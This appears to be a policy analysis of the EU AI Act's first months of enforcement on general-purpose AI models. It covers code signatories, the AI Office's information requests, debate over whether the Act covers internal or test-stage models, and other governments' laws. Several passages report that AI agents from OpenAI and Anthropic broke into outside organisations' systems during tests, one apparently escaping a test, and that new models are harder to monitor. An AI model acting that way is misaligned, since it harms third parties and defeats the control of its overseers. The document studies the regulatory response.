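In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers that fought against rules for these models in 2023, also signed. An older version of the Commission's page listed 28 companies. Eight of those are no longer on it, but none of the eight is a major model developer.

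Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. xAI must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. The Act still applies to Meta, but the company has made none of the specific commitments above, including those on outside evaluation and incident deadlines. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. The code covers most of the leading American companies, but not some of the most important developers of downloadable models, which Larks and Levin had been particularly concerned about.

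### What became of his advice

Levin had urged people worried about catastrophic risk to join standards bodies. So far, this has been a less direct way to influence frontier models than he expected, because the standards committee JTC 21 has been working on high-risk systems. Someone who joined in early 2024 would have gained useful experience but had no standard for general-purpose models to work on. They could still help shape one if the Commission eventually asks for it.

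His concern about who sits on these bodies has held up better. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission met in January 2025 with representatives of a complainant who had asked about transparency and the range of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

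Policy research turned out to be a more direct route. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and one of the best-known voices on AI risk, chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake chaired another working group behind the safety chapter. One of its vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had suggested to Levin that foreign regulators might defer to the AI Office. Levin had named GovAI's work as an example of the research that people in Brussels needed. There is no evidence that his post led anyone to take part, but researchers of the kind he had in mind helped write the rules. Others are now trying to fill the gaps. Charnock and colleagues, for example, have proposed a common way to describe how much access evaluators get.

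Levin had also expected the AI Office to struggle to recruit people with technical knowledge. In July 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs praised the skilled specialists it had already hired but wanted many more, and called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They recommended higher pay, faster hiring and headhunting, as at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

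## Has the law changed what companies and governments do?

The law has changed some of what companies do, but as of 6 December 2026, four months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model or restricted any model. There is little evidence that other governments have copied these rules, roughly as Levin expected.

### The first four months of enforcement

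Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on private talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, remembers that period as very cooperative.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There were two sets of questions, which press accounts often combine when they say that more than 30 providers received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the 30-odd companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Many had not published the required summary of their training content. Only some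 developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some providers received nothing because her staff were already in close contact with them.

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In October Virkkunen confirmed that both companies and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit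 über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026).

It is unclear how many rounds of questions the Commission sent. The topics Virkkunen listed in an October speech match those of August, so some of the October news may have been about the August requests. The later questions were more specific. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

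On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

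The Commission has used only the mildest of its powers, which is to request information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. It can also test a model itself and order the provider to reduce risks. Risto Uuk, who follows the Act for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that information requests alone are not enough to enforce it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the stronger powers also have a weakness, because a provider facing restrictions can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model.

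### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The two cases raise the legal question of whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Levin did not discuss this, although his argument about leverage depends on the answer. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. But Article 55 requires upper-tier providers to assess and mitigate risks that come from a model's development.

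On the narrow reading, the exclusion means the Act does not apply. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent had escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

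The Commission has defended a broader reading. It told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An unnamed official was more cautious, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

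The official's argument has the least support in the text. The Act's duties apply to companies that supply a model, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. The risk-assessment argument is stronger, at least for models that a company later releases in the EU. The Commission could ask whether the provider of a model now on sale had assessed the risks of developing it, as Article 55 requires, without treating the test itself as a regulated activity.

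That may not be enough in OpenAI's case. According to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI never releases that model, the Commission would need to show that internal use can also bring a model under the Act.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out how it might. He works at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour. His argument has three steps:

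1. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union".
2. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
3. So if a developer's staff in Paris use an unreleased model through an internal coding tool, the developer arguably owes the Act's duties for that model.

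On this view, the exemption in Article 2(8) applies only before any use, inside or outside the company. Pistillo thinks a separate exclusion, for models and systems built solely for scientific research, is narrow. By analogy with EU chemicals law, it might cover a small model that researchers train to study deception under controlled conditions, but not work to improve a company's products.

There are good objections to this. The Act's article on scope mentions only placing general-purpose models on the market, not putting them into service. Use by staff only in California would not meet the first step, though Pistillo suggests the Act might still apply if people in the EU used the system's output. The law firm Weil advises that purely internal models are generally outside the Act, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. But the exception for internal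 use does not extend to models with systemic risk, which weakens this objection for frontier models. Pistillo calls the question open.

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. A company in that position would have no duties under the Act during those months if Scannell's reading is right, but could have all the upper-tier duties from the day its European staff began to use the model if Pistillo's is.

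Levin thought the EU would have the most influence outside Europe where its rules applied to training, because companies train one model for the whole world. The Commission reads the rules as applying to the training of any upper-tier model intended for Europe. On the narrow reading, they apply less directly, but a company that wants to sell a model in Europe still has to account for development risks when releasing it. Levin's argument is weakest for a model that a company keeps to itself, because the company has no European sales of that model to lose.

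### What companies have done

Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, and the European Commission says they are implementing it. It is harder to tell how much their behaviour has changed, because their talks with the AI Office are private and many of the code's measures were already company practice.

Incident reporting gives a more direct test, and the results are mixed. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an earlier incident from May, though the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required it to, according to Soares. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the Commission, has warned that many other incidents may go unreported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), a legal analysis, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

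Compliance with the simpler rules has also been patchy. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright a year after the duty to publish a summary of training content began to apply. Companies can produce such a summary without new safety research, so technical difficulty does not explain the delay well.

Levin thought companies might leave the EU if the rules were clumsy or very expensive. Some have held back products, but the best-known cases involve other laws. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute was over data protection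 law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. These cases support Levin's general point that companies will withhold products from Europe, but they do not show that the AI Act has caused any company to leave.

Leaving the EU market is easier for companies with few European customers. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to write contracts that exclude use in the EU. A frontier developer that did this would give up far more revenue.

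Levin also expected that companies might fight the rules in court. No developer is known to have sued over the rules for general-purpose models. The absence of known lawsuits may be weak evidence that companies accept the rules, since the Commission has not yet made a decision costly enough to be worth challenging. A fine over the summer's incidents would give OpenAI or Anthropic a reason to sue, and the EU's courts could then settle whether the Act covers testing.

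OpenAI and Anthropic are also under pressure in the United States. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies, and a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. If the two companies now tighten their testing, it will be hard to say how much of the change is due to the EU AI Act.

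### Can the AI Office do the job?

Levin had come to think that most of the Act's value would lie in implementation. The AI Office is now better equipped for this. According to Mätzler, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was also adding staff as enforcement began.

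The AI Office is probably still too small. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission must give the office political backing, resources and technical expertise for it to act immediately.

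The system relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. In November 2026 Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, published an open letter calling on EU leaders to give the EU the ability to check providers' claims for itself, such as how much compute they use and what their evaluations found. Without that ability, the AI Office can compare a company's documents with the rules, but it is harder to tell whether the documents are true.

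Levin had urged people worried about catastrophic risk to work in and around these institutions, and some now hold senior advisory posts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who previously ran Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs the scientific panel. At a meeting in October, the panel told Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices.

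The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed much of the rest of the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, when the standards for high-risk systems were running late. Employers, banks and others that use such systems now have until December 2027, instead of August 2026, to meet some of the main duties. Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The marking requirement is one of the few application rules Levin had discussed.

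The amendments delayed the rules for AI in hiring and lending, but not enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which Levin's readers cared about most. However, they also moved oversight of some AI systems to the AI Office, which was already short of staff.

### Have other governments copied the rules?

Levin had seen few signs that the United States or Britain would copy the EU. American states have since passed laws that look similar in places, but the similarity is weak evidence that they copied the EU.

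California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Companies that follow the Code of Practice also write a framework and report incidents, but they submit the framework to the AI Office and need not publish it in full. California and the EU could both have taken these ideas from leading developers, which had published safety frameworks before either text was final. SB 53 differs from the EU rules in using the higher American compute threshold and capping fines at $1 million per violation.

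California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which the AI Act does not explicitly mention, as Pistillo notes. An Illinois law lists development among the activities that can trigger its rules, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment. The EU could draw on these state laws if it decides to close the gap that the OpenAI case exposed.

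The evidence that American states have copied each other is stronger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she said that it built on California's framework, so her stated model was California rather than the EU.

South Korea is a more likely case of EU influence. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, a few months after the EU's law entered into force, and took effect in January 2026. It puts special duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups it with the EU's and Vietnam's laws as regulating AI through product safety. But for the most capable models, the part that mattered to Levin, South Korea set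 its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the American figure. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The Korean law may owe its general structure to Europe, but it can't put the same pressure on these companies as the EU can.

Markus Anderljung had suggested that foreign regulators might defer to the AI Office. They have also had no chance to do so, because the office has not yet published any finding against a frontier developer. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission has opened its own investigation into the same companies.

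Levin also hoped the Act would be a step towards international agreements. In September 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading AI developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, hoping a weakened President Trump would be easier to persuade. Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. She argues that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again.

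The negotiations have not yet produced an agreement. Von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, but it would take time. Levin had imagined the EU connecting the United States and China, but the EU's latest effort is aimed mainly at Washington. Its most direct recent contact with Chinese developers over AI safety may be the requests for information it sent them.
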